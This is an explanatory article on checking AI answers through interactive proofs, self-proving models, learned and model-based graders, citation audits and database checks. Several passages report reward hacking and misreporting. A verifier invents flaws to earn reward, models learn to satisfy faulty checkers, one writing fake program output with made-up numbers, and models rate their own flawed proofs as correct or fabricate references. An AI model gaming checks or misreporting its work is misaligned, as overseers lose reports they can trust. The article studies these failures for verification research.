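Some claims are easier to check by asking the model questions than by reading a written proof. Suppose a model claims that two graphs with a thousand points each are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the graphs by tossing a coin, renames its points at random and asks the model which graph it started from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough model can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the renamed graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the model can only guess. A false claim has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

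This is an interactive proof, an idea that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. A prover that nobody has to trust answers questions from a checker with limited computing time. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, adapt completeness and soundness to this kind of exchange. An honest prover must always be able to win acceptance for the correct answer, and the checker has soundness error $s$ if

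$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y] \le s$$

for every question, every wrong answer $y$ and every prover, however powerful. In the graph example, $s$ is $1/2$ for one round and $2^{-20}$ for 20.

The prover may have the checker's code but not its coin tosses, since a prover given the checker's choice of graph would pass every time.

A limited checker can verify much more if it can question the prover. As Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) note in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, the yes-or-no questions that have interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, which a computer can settle with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether a logical formula is unsatisfiable; nobody knows whether short written proofs of this always exist. In principle, a checker could confirm a result like Heule's on five colours through a fairly short exchange, without reading 2,000 terabytes of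 proof. However, the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computation. A narrower range of problems has "doubly efficient" proofs, in which the honest prover's work is manageable too.

### Self-proving models

Amit and colleagues apply this to language models. A self-proving model answers a question and then has to convince a fixed checker, written by people, that the answer is correct. The model is $\beta$-self-proving if

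$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[V \text{ accepts the model's answer to } x] \ge \beta,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution from which the questions come. An accepted answer is either correct or wrong, and the checker accepts a wrong one with probability at most $s$. Therefore

$$\beta \;\le\; \Pr[\text{accepted and correct}] + \Pr[\text{accepted and wrong}] \;\le\; \Pr[\text{correct}] + s,$$

so the model is correct with probability at least $\beta - s$.

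$\beta$ is an average over questions, so a model with $\beta = 0.96$ may fail on every question of some rare type, and a different mix of questions may lower $\beta$. But the soundness guarantee holds for each question separately and for any model, so a user can run the checker on a particular answer without knowing how the model was trained or how well it does on average.

A small $s$ doesn't mean that accepted answers are rarely wrong. Suppose $s = 0.01$ and a poor model is correct on only 1% of questions. If it proves all its correct answers and the checker accepts 1% of its wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. More rounds of questioning would lower this share by making $s$ smaller, and if $s = 0$, no accepted answer is wrong.

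Amit and colleagues tested their idea on greatest common divisors, where $s$ is 0. Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. The checker can confirm that 18 divides both, because $252 = 14 \cdot 18$ and $198 = 11 \cdot 18$. To show that no common divisor is larger, the model also supplies the numbers 4 and $-5$, for which

$$4 \cdot 252 - 5 \cdot 198 = 1008 - 990 = 18.$$

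Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side. It therefore divides 18 and can't be larger than 18.

The multipliers 4 and $-5$ are called Bézout coefficients, and every pair of positive whole numbers has some. No coefficients work for a wrong answer. For example, 9 also divides both numbers, but every whole-number combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18, so no multipliers give 9. The coefficients are an ordinary certificate because checking them requires no interaction. The check takes only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

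### Training a model to supply proofs

Transcript Learning, one of the paper's two training methods, needs a supply of proofs that the checker accepts. For greatest common divisors, Euclid's algorithm provides them. It repeatedly takes remainders:

$$252 - 198 = 54, \qquad 198 - 3 \cdot 54 = 36, \qquad 54 - 36 = 18.$$

Substituting backwards through these equations gives 4 and $-5$. Training then repeats three steps:

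1. Take a question and an accepted transcript, which contains the correct answer, any questions from the checker and the honest prover's replies.
2. Calculate the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer and the replies, given everything before it.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to make the whole transcript more probable.

This raises the probability that the model reproduces the honest prover's transcript exactly. The checker may accept the model's proof more often than the model matches that transcript, because a claim can have several proofs. For instance, $-7 \cdot 252 + 9 \cdot 198$ is also 18.

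When proofs are hard to find, it may be possible to make training examples by working backwards from a proof to a question. One kind of certificate for a prime $p$ relies on the factors of $p - 1$, and factoring a large number is hard. But a program can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns specific to the program that made them.

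Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the other method, needs no example proofs:

1. Draw a question and let the model answer it.
2. Run the checker, and let the model reply to anything it asks.
3. If the checker accepts, make the model's answer and replies more probable. Otherwise change nothing.

On average, these adjustments move the parameters in the direction that raises the model's acceptance rate fastest. A model whose proofs always fail learns nothing this way, so it makes sense to start from a model already partly trained with Transcript Learning.

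The experiment used a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters and pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Correct | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | no proofs |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The annotations are intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm. The model writes them before its proof, and the checker never sees them. Models trained this way also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than the annotations covered, so they had learned to do more than carry out the steps they were shown. Training with verifier feedback took more than a month on one graphics processor, while runs with annotations took about 75 minutes each. The paper's text and captions give slightly different figures for the feedback run, with a final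 rate of 79.3% in one place and a starting rate of either 40% or 48%.

The model trained only on answers is wrong about twice in 1,000 questions, and its output doesn't show which answers are wrong. The model trained with annotations is wrong about 14 times in 1,000, but the checker confirms 960 of its answers. The other 40 include all 14 mistakes and about 26 correct answers without a valid proof. For most purposes the second model seems more useful, even though it makes more mistakes.

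A conventional program finds Bézout coefficients instantly, so the experiment matters only as evidence that a neural network can learn to prove its answers. Each task also needs its own trained model. Amit and colleagues suggest one general model might learn to satisfy many checkers, but they did not build one.

### Checkers that learn

People can write an exact checker for greatest common divisors, but nobody has written one for mathematical arguments in ordinary English. One alternative is to train the checker as well. In a prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, one neural network learns to persuade a second, the checker, which learns to give the right verdict. The hope is that training will settle into a state where the checker accepts only true claims.

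Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this need not happen. They consider games in which the prover sends a single message, and construct a problem that has a valid proof system. Even so, a stable outcome of the game can be an invalid proof system, and a valid proof system need not be a stable outcome. They also propose games with several rounds of questions, and games in which the checker cross-examines two provers through separate channels. In theory, these can handle harder problems than single-message games can. But a trained checker learns from labelled examples, and making few mistakes on those examples doesn't limit how often it errs on the worst case. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore also consider training against the worst example in the data, which helps only if the data contain an example close to the true worst case.

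*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applied such a game to grade-school mathematics. It reports a tension between getting answers right and writing solutions a judge can follow. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the helpful prover became more accurate during training and the checker became harder to fool. But the checker was still a neural network with no proven bound on its soundness error.

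The Chinese company DeepSeek took a similar approach to much harder mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a verifier to predict the scores without seeing a reference solution. However, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. To prevent this, they added a "meta-verifier", a model that judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier itself measured that quality.

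Next they trained a model to write proofs and assess them. Before this training, a model that wrote and assessed a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward therefore included a payment for honesty:

$$R = 0.76\,t + 0.24\,(1 - |t' - t|)\,m,$$

where $t$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $t'$ is the model's own score and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a model that claims it is perfect earns nothing, while one that describes the flaws accurately earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

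In the last two rounds of training, software labelled the new proofs without human help. It ran many analyses of each proof and had the model vote on whether each reported flaw was real. If no analysis found a real flaw, it labelled the proof correct. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof enters the training data labelled correct, and the next verifier learns to accept the flaw.

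For the hardest problems, the system generated and revised proofs until one passed 64 separate checks by the same model. Experts then graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

### How often trained graders are wrong

A successor to DeepSeek's system officially entered the 2026 IMO. It was based on three versions of Nvidia's model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the original, one fine-tuned on example proofs and assessments, and one trained by reinforcement learning. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, report that it scored 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. They kept most of DeepSeek's reward but removed the part that rewarded honest self-assessment, and left the checking to a panel of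 models.

They measured the panel's errors on 300 proofs. Three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) served as a jury that decided which proofs were correct. Each version of Nemotron judged every proof eight times:

| Who judges, and how many must approve | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original version, all 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
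| Reinforcement version, all 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version, all 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned and reinforcement, all 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| The same two, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| The same two, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The competition system required all 16 approvals. Moshkov and colleagues chose this rule because accepting an incorrect proof ends the search, while a correct proof that the panel rejects can still be revised or used as a fallback. The rule works fairly well because the two versions tend to catch each other's mistakes. The test set contains an unusually large share of difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the rates are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting errors elsewhere.

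The 1.1% figure understates the risk that an accepted proof is flawed. The panel accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave full marks to 23. Of the other two, one had a minor formal defect and one had a conclusion that a counterexample refutes. So 8% of the accepted proofs were flawed, or 4% if the minor defect doesn't count.

Asking the same models again would not have helped, since all three versions approved the worthless proof eight times each. If each judgment had an independent 50% chance of missing the error, 24 approvals in a row would happen about once in 17 million tries. The judgments clearly share blind spots, and DeepSeek's 64 checks by a single model probably do too. Models from other companies can also share them. At the IMO, the panel and the independent jury both estimated a score of about 32, two points too high, because both gave too much credit to the same two proofs.

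In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared model graders with people. They planted errors in correct solutions to six US olympiad problems to make 48 test solutions, each worth 0 to 7 points. They measured agreement by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalizes large disagreements most. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

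Taking the most common of 16 grades helped only a little. A better method had the model write an argument for each possible grade and then judge the arguments. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement was 0.63 with this method, up from 0.45 when using the most common grade. The method needs a reference solution, which doesn't exist for a new theorem. Stronger models have appeared since Gemini 3 Pro and may grade better.

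*LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on proving new, research-level lemmas. Mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted and confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on which model wrote the proof. A model's approval is therefore a reason to read a proof, but the reader should still check it.

### Asking a model to check before it answers

An approach that takes less compute changes only the prompt. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) give the model a candidate answer, which can be arbitrary, and ask it to check that answer before solving the problem. In a classic puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents. If the prompt suggests $1 for the ball, the model works out that the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3. Writing down how both conditions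 apply makes the model more likely to find the correct answer, 5 cents.

On mathematics and science questions, this method beat ordinary step-by-step prompting for models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, but used about 20% to 50% more tokens. Gemini 3 Pro reached 94.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with about 30% fewer errors than before. Because the set has only 198 questions, that is about four more correct answers.

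Verifying first can make a correct answer more likely, but it gives the reader no evidence about that answer, because the model checks a throwaway suggestion and not its final answer. The reader can easily check the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, but that would be true with any prompt.

### Training against an imperfect checker

Reasoning models are now routinely trained to satisfy a checker, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Amit and colleagues point out that this is a version of their verifier-feedback method. However, the checkers commonly used are rarely sound, and a model can learn to satisfy one without getting more answers right.

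Let $c$ be the share of a model's answers that are correct, $\rho^+$ the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a correct one. The share of answers accepted is

$$a = c\,(1 - \rho^-) + (1 - c)\,\rho^+ = \rho^+ + Jc, \qquad \text{where } J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

If the checker errs at random, $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ stay fixed during training. If $J$ is also positive, the model can raise its acceptance rate only by raising $c$. If $J$ is 0, the verdicts carry no information. If $J$ is negative, training favours wrong answers.

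Real checkers tend to make particular mistakes repeatedly, so the model's behaviour affects $\rho^+$, the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. It accepts 47.5% of all answers. If training shifts the wrong answers to a kind that the checker accepts 60% of the time, acceptance rises to 75% while correctness stays at 50%. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the checker accepts.

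Experiments support this distinction. In coding tasks with random checker errors, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best test score only from 0.892 to 0.869, with a single run at each setting. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on long decimal sums, where they could always compute the true answer. Moderate random errors only slowed learning. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in one format, the models switched to another and then improved as usual.

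Repeatedly accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted near misses, it soon accepted almost every answer, so the models had little left to learn from. Another faulty checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracy of 64.3% with one word and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. The second word led the model to write imitation program output with made-up numbers instead of working out the sum.

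The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In another test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides made more mistakes but caused only a plateau.

False acceptances during training don't always harm the model. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models with either the three or so original tests for each task or about a hundred newer ones. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups of models differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. The models had produced the same kinds of wrong program before training, and training did not make those programs more common. Anyone who judged progress by the reward would still have overestimated it. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the training runs were short, so larger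 models might learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

Better tests removed the inflation in Zhang's experiment. Researchers can also find the weak tests in advance by sampling programs from the untrained model and seeing which pass the original tests but fail the stronger ones. Zhang found that this predicted fairly well where training would reward wrong programs. According to *Checking the Checkers*, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of those mistaken rewards.

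Other remedies are less complete. Mathematical corrections for known error rates help with random errors, but nobody has tested them on errors that a model can learn to trigger. Training a model judge on its known failures stops most of them, but a new search finds others. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using an accurate checker at every tenth step was enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

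Outside checks are most needed when a model grades itself. Some methods reward a model for agreeing with the most common answer among its own attempts. In one run described in *Checking the Checkers*, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Another system required a Lean proof of the majority answer before rewarding it. Its models did almost as well as models trained with the true answers, averaging 35.40 against 35.56 across nine benchmarks. About 15% of the answers that passed the Lean check were still wrong, which can happen when the formal statement doesn't match the question.

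## Cited documents as evidence for each constraint

No calculation or formal proof can show where a scientist was born. When the constraints in a request are facts about the world, the evidence is usually a document, and the answer has to identify the document and the relevant passage. Language models that search the web now supply citations routinely. For a citation to count as evidence, it has to pass four checks:

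1. The source exists, and the citation gives its title, authors and date correctly.
2. The source contains the quoted passage.
3. The passage supports the claim.
4. The claim concerns the proposed answer, and not someone or something else with a similar name or description.

A program can do most of the first two by looking up an identifier and searching a text. The other two usually need a reader or a model to judge them.

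### How often citations fail

Models fail even the first check fairly often. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with wrong details. It cites an analysis of 100 faulty references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Two-thirds of the references were completely made up, and all 100 had several wrong fields. *CiteAudit* (2026) offers a benchmark for tools that catch such references. Even systems that could search the web fabricated between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

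The result of the second check depends on what counts as the same text. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) standardises the characters, removes spaces and looks for the quotation in the interview transcript. DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations passed 95.0% of the time and GPT-5.4's 46.9%, although the sample was ten transcripts and the prompt didn't ask for exact copying. Ignoring punctuation too raised GPT-5.4's rate to 59.4%. Ignoring punctuation is probably harmless in most cases, but it would make "No evidence of fraud" match its opposite, "No: evidence of fraud".

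A quotation can be genuine without fully supporting the claim it is cited for. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model judged whether quotations that had already passed the text search supported their clinical claims. Of Claude Opus 5's pairs of claim and quotation, 99.7% passed under a lenient standard and 37.8% under a strict one. Long claims did worse for most models, presumably because they contain more details to support. Claude Sonnet 5's strict rate was 68.8% for claims under 25 words and 25.3% for claims of 35 words or more. GPT-5-mini's strict rate was still about 79% for long claims, so length doesn't fully explain the results.

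Models that check citations make a related mistake. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers replaced the page cited in a legal document with another page from the same case. The new page often dealt with the same dispute and statute, and the models tended to accept this overlap as support. In the basic set-up, GPT-5 caught 55.5% of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 11.6% of correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% and wrongly flagged 4.1%. Most of the examples contained a verbatim quotation, so a text search of the cited page should catch many of the wrong pages without a model.

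Overall scores depend heavily on the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that citation accuracy on one 2025 benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, while the best system on DRACO, a 2026 benchmark, scored only 65% for citation quality. The tasks differ, so this isn't evidence of a decline. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces the practice of scoring citations claim by claim to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark. Newer work, such as *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which tests 14 models, checks separately whether links open, whether the pages are relevant and whether they support the stated facts.

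### A worked example with Nobel Prizes

Suppose someone asks for a scientist born in Warsaw who won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences. Marie Curie is a correct answer, but Linus Pauling, who also won two Nobel Prizes, is not.

| Constraint | Suitable source | Marie Curie | Linus Pauling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | Birth record or biography | Yes, in 1867 | No, in Portland, Oregon |
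| Nobel Prize in a science | Prize announcement | Physics, 1903 | Chemistry, 1954 |
| Nobel Prize in another science | Prize announcement | Chemistry, 1911 | No, his other prize was for peace, in 1962 |

Pauling's birthplace already rules him out, but a careless checker would get the last row wrong. Many pages correctly describe him as a scientist who won two Nobel Prizes in different fields, which is close enough to the constraint that a checker looking for matching topics would accept it. John Bardeen also comes close, but he fails for a different reason, because both of his prizes were in physics.

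The fourth check matters here because other members of Marie Curie's family also won Nobel Prizes. Her husband Pierre shared the 1903 physics prize with her, and their daughter Irène Joliot-Curie shared the 1935 chemistry prize with her own husband, Frédéric. A model could find one passage about "Curie" and the physics prize and another about "Curie" and the chemistry prize, and combine Pierre and Irène into a single laureate in two sciences. Both sources would exist, both quotations would be accurate, and each passage would support a true statement, but the statements would be about different people.

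Now suppose the answer adds that Curie is the only such person. Write $C(z)$ for the claim that $z$ meets all the constraints. The documents in the table establish $C(\text{Curie})$, but uniqueness is the claim that

$$C(z) \Rightarrow z = \text{Curie} \quad \text{for every person } z.$$

Documents about Marie Curie can't establish that she is the only person to have won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences, because that claim is also about everyone else. A search that finds no second person is weak evidence, because it may have missed someone. Establishing the claim requires a complete list that must include anyone who qualifies. The official Nobel records name every winner in physics, chemistry and medicine, so a program can compare the three lists and report anyone who appears on more than one.

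The program has to recognise when two forms of a name refer to the same person and when two people have the same name. The lists also have to be current. A list of double laureates from 2021 would omit Barry Sharpless, who won his second chemistry prize in 2022. His omission wouldn't change the answer to this question, but omitting a future laureate might.

To show that an answer is unique, a complete list is needed for only one of the constraints, preferably the narrowest. A list of all the scientists born in Warsaw is unnecessary, because anyone who meets the constraints must appear on the prize lists. If several people had won in two sciences, excluding each of the others would require evidence that they were born somewhere else, not just a failure to find their birthplace. Many claims of uniqueness, such as that someone was the only laureate who disliked coffee, would be very hard to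 prove because no such list exists.

### Checking one constraint at a time

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, automate this kind of table. Their method, FineVerify, first has a model split a question into $m$ separate requirements. The same model then searches for an answer, and in a separate step it looks for evidence on each requirement and gives one of three labels: "supported", "contradicted" or "not found". The answer's score is the share of its requirements that are supported:

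$$s = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi(j_i), \qquad \phi(j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \text{ is "supported"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If an answer scores 1, FineVerify returns it and stops. Otherwise it generates another, up to a set limit, and if none scores 1, it returns the one with the highest score. Because the requirements stay the same, it can compare answers directly and reuse the result when an answer comes up again.

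With up to four attempts per question, FineVerify raised GPT-5-mini's average accuracy on four search benchmarks from 59.2% to 67.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 71.3% to 76.9%. Most of that gain seems to come from having several answers to choose from. Picking the answer in which GPT-5-mini expressed the most confidence gave 65.8%, and asking Gemini to combine its four answers gave 76.8%. With more attempts, FineVerify's advantage grew. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard questions with about 13 requirements each, it raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16, while the other methods levelled off.

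Checking added little to the total cost. One attempt by GPT-5-mini cost $0.11 on average, four attempts cost $0.41, and FineVerify cost $0.45. Stopping early and reusing results saved nearly as much as the checks added.

For someone who wants evidence about a particular answer, the labels are more useful than the accuracy gain. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 266 labels by hand and agreed with about 96% of them. That agreement rate makes the checker look more reliable than it is, because most of the requirements they reviewed were met. In the sample's wrong answers, GPT-5-mini marked one of about 35 failed requirements as supported, while Gemini marked four of about 20. These rates are rough because the sample had only five wrong answers per model.

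Wrong answers also met many requirements. Gemini marked 80.7% of the checks on its wrong answers as supported. An answer that meets 12 of 13 requirements scores 0.92 but is still wrong, and FineVerify returns it if it finds nothing better. A user should therefore see the whole list of labels and treat any answer without full support as unconfirmed.

"Not found" needs its own label because it can mean that the answer is wrong or that the search failed. In one case, the correct answer was Finland, and the evidence was a 2023 figure on an OECD page. The page showed 2022 by default, and FineVerify couldn't click the control to switch to 2023, so it returned "not found". But counting "not found" as support would be worse. When Zhao and colleagues tried it, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%.

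Splitting the question can change its meaning, just as translating a requirement into code can. The researchers found one error in 60 decompositions. A question described an author who "was nominated twice for a writing award", and Gemini split this into a nomination for one writing award and a nomination for a second writing award. Someone nominated twice for the same award would meet the original constraint but might fail the new one. Splitting can also make a constraint too loose. If a model splits "won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences" into "is a scientist" and "won two Nobel Prizes", Pauling passes both even though one of his prizes was for Peace.

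FineVerify also exposed mistakes in the benchmark, and the researchers confirmed ten errors among 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. One question required the writer of an article about *The Little Mermaid* to have also won an architecture medal, but the medal had gone to someone else with the same name. FineVerify had marked that requirement "not found".

Six of the ten errors concerned uniqueness. These questions were supposed to have a single answer, but other answers also had full support. In three cases, the extra answers were other names for the same person or place. In the other three, they were different answers. For example, two books by the same author both fitted a question about a book on an addictive substance. The researchers found these cases by turning off the rule that stops at the first fully supported answer. With that rule on, FineVerify can't give evidence of uniqueness because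 it never searches for a second answer.

*PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a stricter standard for evidence. Its checker must find that the cited passages both support an answer and distinguish it from plausible alternatives. It also checks each intermediate finding before the system builds on it. One example question is how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. A system that wrongly chose Ronald Reagan could find accurate facts about his wife, calculate her age correctly and still give a wrong answer. Removing both the checker and the rules requiring citations lowered accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus by 16 points. But the checker can compare an answer only with alternatives that someone has thought of, so it doesn't establish that the answer is unique either.

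### Whether the evidence reaches the answer

In a long search, an AI system may look up every constraint and still base its answer on what it found for only a few of them. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this by turning the record of a search into a graph. Each query is a point, and a link from it means that its results contributed to a later query or to the answer. Content that comes from neither the question nor the search results is linked to a point called "prior knowledge", which represents the model's memory.

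The researchers applied the method to 1,350 searches by five agents. In one failed search, the queries behind the answer covered only half of the question's constraints. The researchers then tested whether constraint coverage could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones more generally. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct search scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On BrowseComp, counting the constraints that appeared in any query gave an AUC of 0.459, which suggests that searching for a constraint is poor evidence that the answer meets it. Counting only the constraints on the main chain of evidence leading to the answer gave 0.764.

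In 100 hand-labelled graphs, 8.8% of the links came from the model's prior knowledge. Such content may be correct, but the reader has no document to check it against. It was most informative when it fed into the answer. On one benchmark, counting it only in those cases raised the AUC of the combined score from 0.777 to 0.840.

An answer can be wrong even when its graph scores well. On BrowseComp, 55.6% of the answers in the top third by combined score were correct, compared with 8.4% in the bottom third. One agent decided without evidence that a set of clues pointed to the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic, and it kept collecting facts about them even after finding some that contradicted the question. Its search scored well because all the constraints appeared along the path to the answer. The graph shows whether a constraint was used, but someone still has to check whether the answer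 satisfies it.

Turali and colleagues measure the gap between correct answers and checkable ones more directly, by counting a correct answer only if its content can be recovered from the evidence the system saved. On BrowseComp-Plus, this lowered PANINI-DR's score from 73.3% to 70.7% and Re-TRAC's from 39.3% to 14.0%. Re-TRAC compresses its search history as it goes, so it may have found evidence for some of the answers that no longer counted and then discarded it. A reader can't tell whether this happened or the system just happened to remember the answer correctly.

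*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) tested 25 models on questions that required discovering a chain of facts on Wikipedia, and found that the models almost never declined to answer when they had failed to find the evidence they needed.

### Rewarding supported relations

Training usually rewards a search agent for a correct final answer, whether or not it found any evidence. *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why training should reward evidence separately. Searches that cited no relevant evidence ended in a correct answer 18.0% of the time. This rose to 30.8% when the cited documents supported only the identity of the people or things involved, and to 69.1% when they also supported a relation between them. For the Nobel question, a page that mentions Marie Curie supports an entity, and a page that gives Warsaw as her birthplace supports a relation.

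These figures don't prove that finding relations causes correct answers, since easier questions probably produce more of both. STAMP tests the idea by changing the training:

1. Each training question comes with a graph of the facts needed to answer it. After a search, GPT-5.1 judges which cited documents support which entities and relations.
2. Each supported entity or relation earns a credit of 0.03, which its supporting documents share equally.
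3. Each document's credit goes to the step of the search that first brought it up, to a maximum of 0.10 per step.
4. In a successful search, training reinforces a step with credit $c$ by a factor of $1 + c$. In a failed search, it penalises that step by a factor of only $1 - c$.

A failed search is never rewarded, but its useful steps receive a smaller penalty. This changes training much less than it might seem, because only 10% to 12% of steps earn any credit.

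STAMP raised accuracy from 18.9% to 20.9% on BrowseComp, from 30.8% to 36.3% on its Chinese counterpart and from 70.0% to 73.0% on a third benchmark. When Xu and colleagues replaced the model judge with a search for matching names and keywords, accuracy fell to 15.6%, 26.6% and 65.0%, below ordinary training on all three. Text matching works well for confirming a quotation, but here it rewarded pages that merely mentioned the right words. In a human review, the model judge was right about entities roughly 96% of the time. The judge is used only during training, so users of the finished agent still have to check its citations.

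### Support and truth

An answer can pass all four checks and still be false, because the checks establish only that a document supports a claim, and the document may be wrong. One BrowseComp-Plus question asked for a mosque with an interior of more than 400,000 square feet, and the expected answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid in India. Two websites gave its area as about 430,000 square feet, but Wikipedia gave 23,000 square metres, or about 248,000 square feet. A model that found only those two websites would have called the constraint supported. FineVerify found the conflict and marked the constraint "not found". Zhao and colleagues then lowered the threshold to 200,000 square feet, which every source's figure exceeds.

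Two websites that agree are little better evidence than one if the second copied the first. Suppose two reference works each give the wrong birthplace for 2% of people. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same person in only 0.04% of cases. If one copied from the other, both are wrong in 2% of cases, and the second citation adds nothing. The passages seldom reveal copying, so a checker has to look at what each source cites, which came first and whether they share an unusual mistake.

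Sources also differ in how directly they establish a fact. The 1911 announcement by the body that awards the chemistry prize is close to the best possible evidence that Curie won it, because that body's decision is what makes someone a winner. A biography that gives Warsaw as Curie's birthplace reports an event its author didn't witness, so it is only as reliable as the records it relies on. A reader with a reason to doubt the biography would learn much more from the birth record than from a second biography based on the first.

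## Checking scientific answers against databases and physical laws

Many scientific facts are easier to check than the facts in a biography because databases list them under standard names and in standard units. Checking a birthplace means finding the right passage and judging whether it supports the claim, but a program can look up a drug's molecular formula and compare it with a model's answer, element by element. The program can reject some other answers without looking anything up, because they break a physical law or a rule of chemistry.

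Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built a checker of this kind. It works in four steps:

1. Extract each claim that software can test, such as a compound's name paired with a formula.
2. Test the claim by the cheapest means able to decide it. The options, in order, are a syntax check, a lookup of the substance's identity, a comparison with tabulated properties and a quantum-mechanical calculation.
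3. If the claim fails, give the model the reference value.
4. Have the model write its answer again.

Suppose a model gives the formula of the antibiotic ampicillin as $\mathrm{C_{16}H_{19}N_3O_5S}$. The formula is well formed, so it passes the syntax check, but it belongs to amoxicillin, a close relative with one more oxygen atom. PubChem, a public database of chemicals, lists ampicillin as $\mathrm{C_{16}H_{19}N_3O_4S}$, so the claim fails the identity check. The model then gets the correct formula to use in its next attempt.

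Most checks took little computation. The syntax check settled 41% of the checkable claims, identity lookups 49%, and property tables the remaining 10%. No claim needed the quantum-mechanical calculation.

Polat and colleagues tested four models on 528 prompts, three times each. Without the checker, the models made no mistakes in the formulas of well-known compounds, but 58% of their formulas for the rarest group, which includes recent drugs, were wrong. Overall, the checker reduced the share of wrong formulas from 22% to 4%:

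| Model | Wrong formulas without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% |
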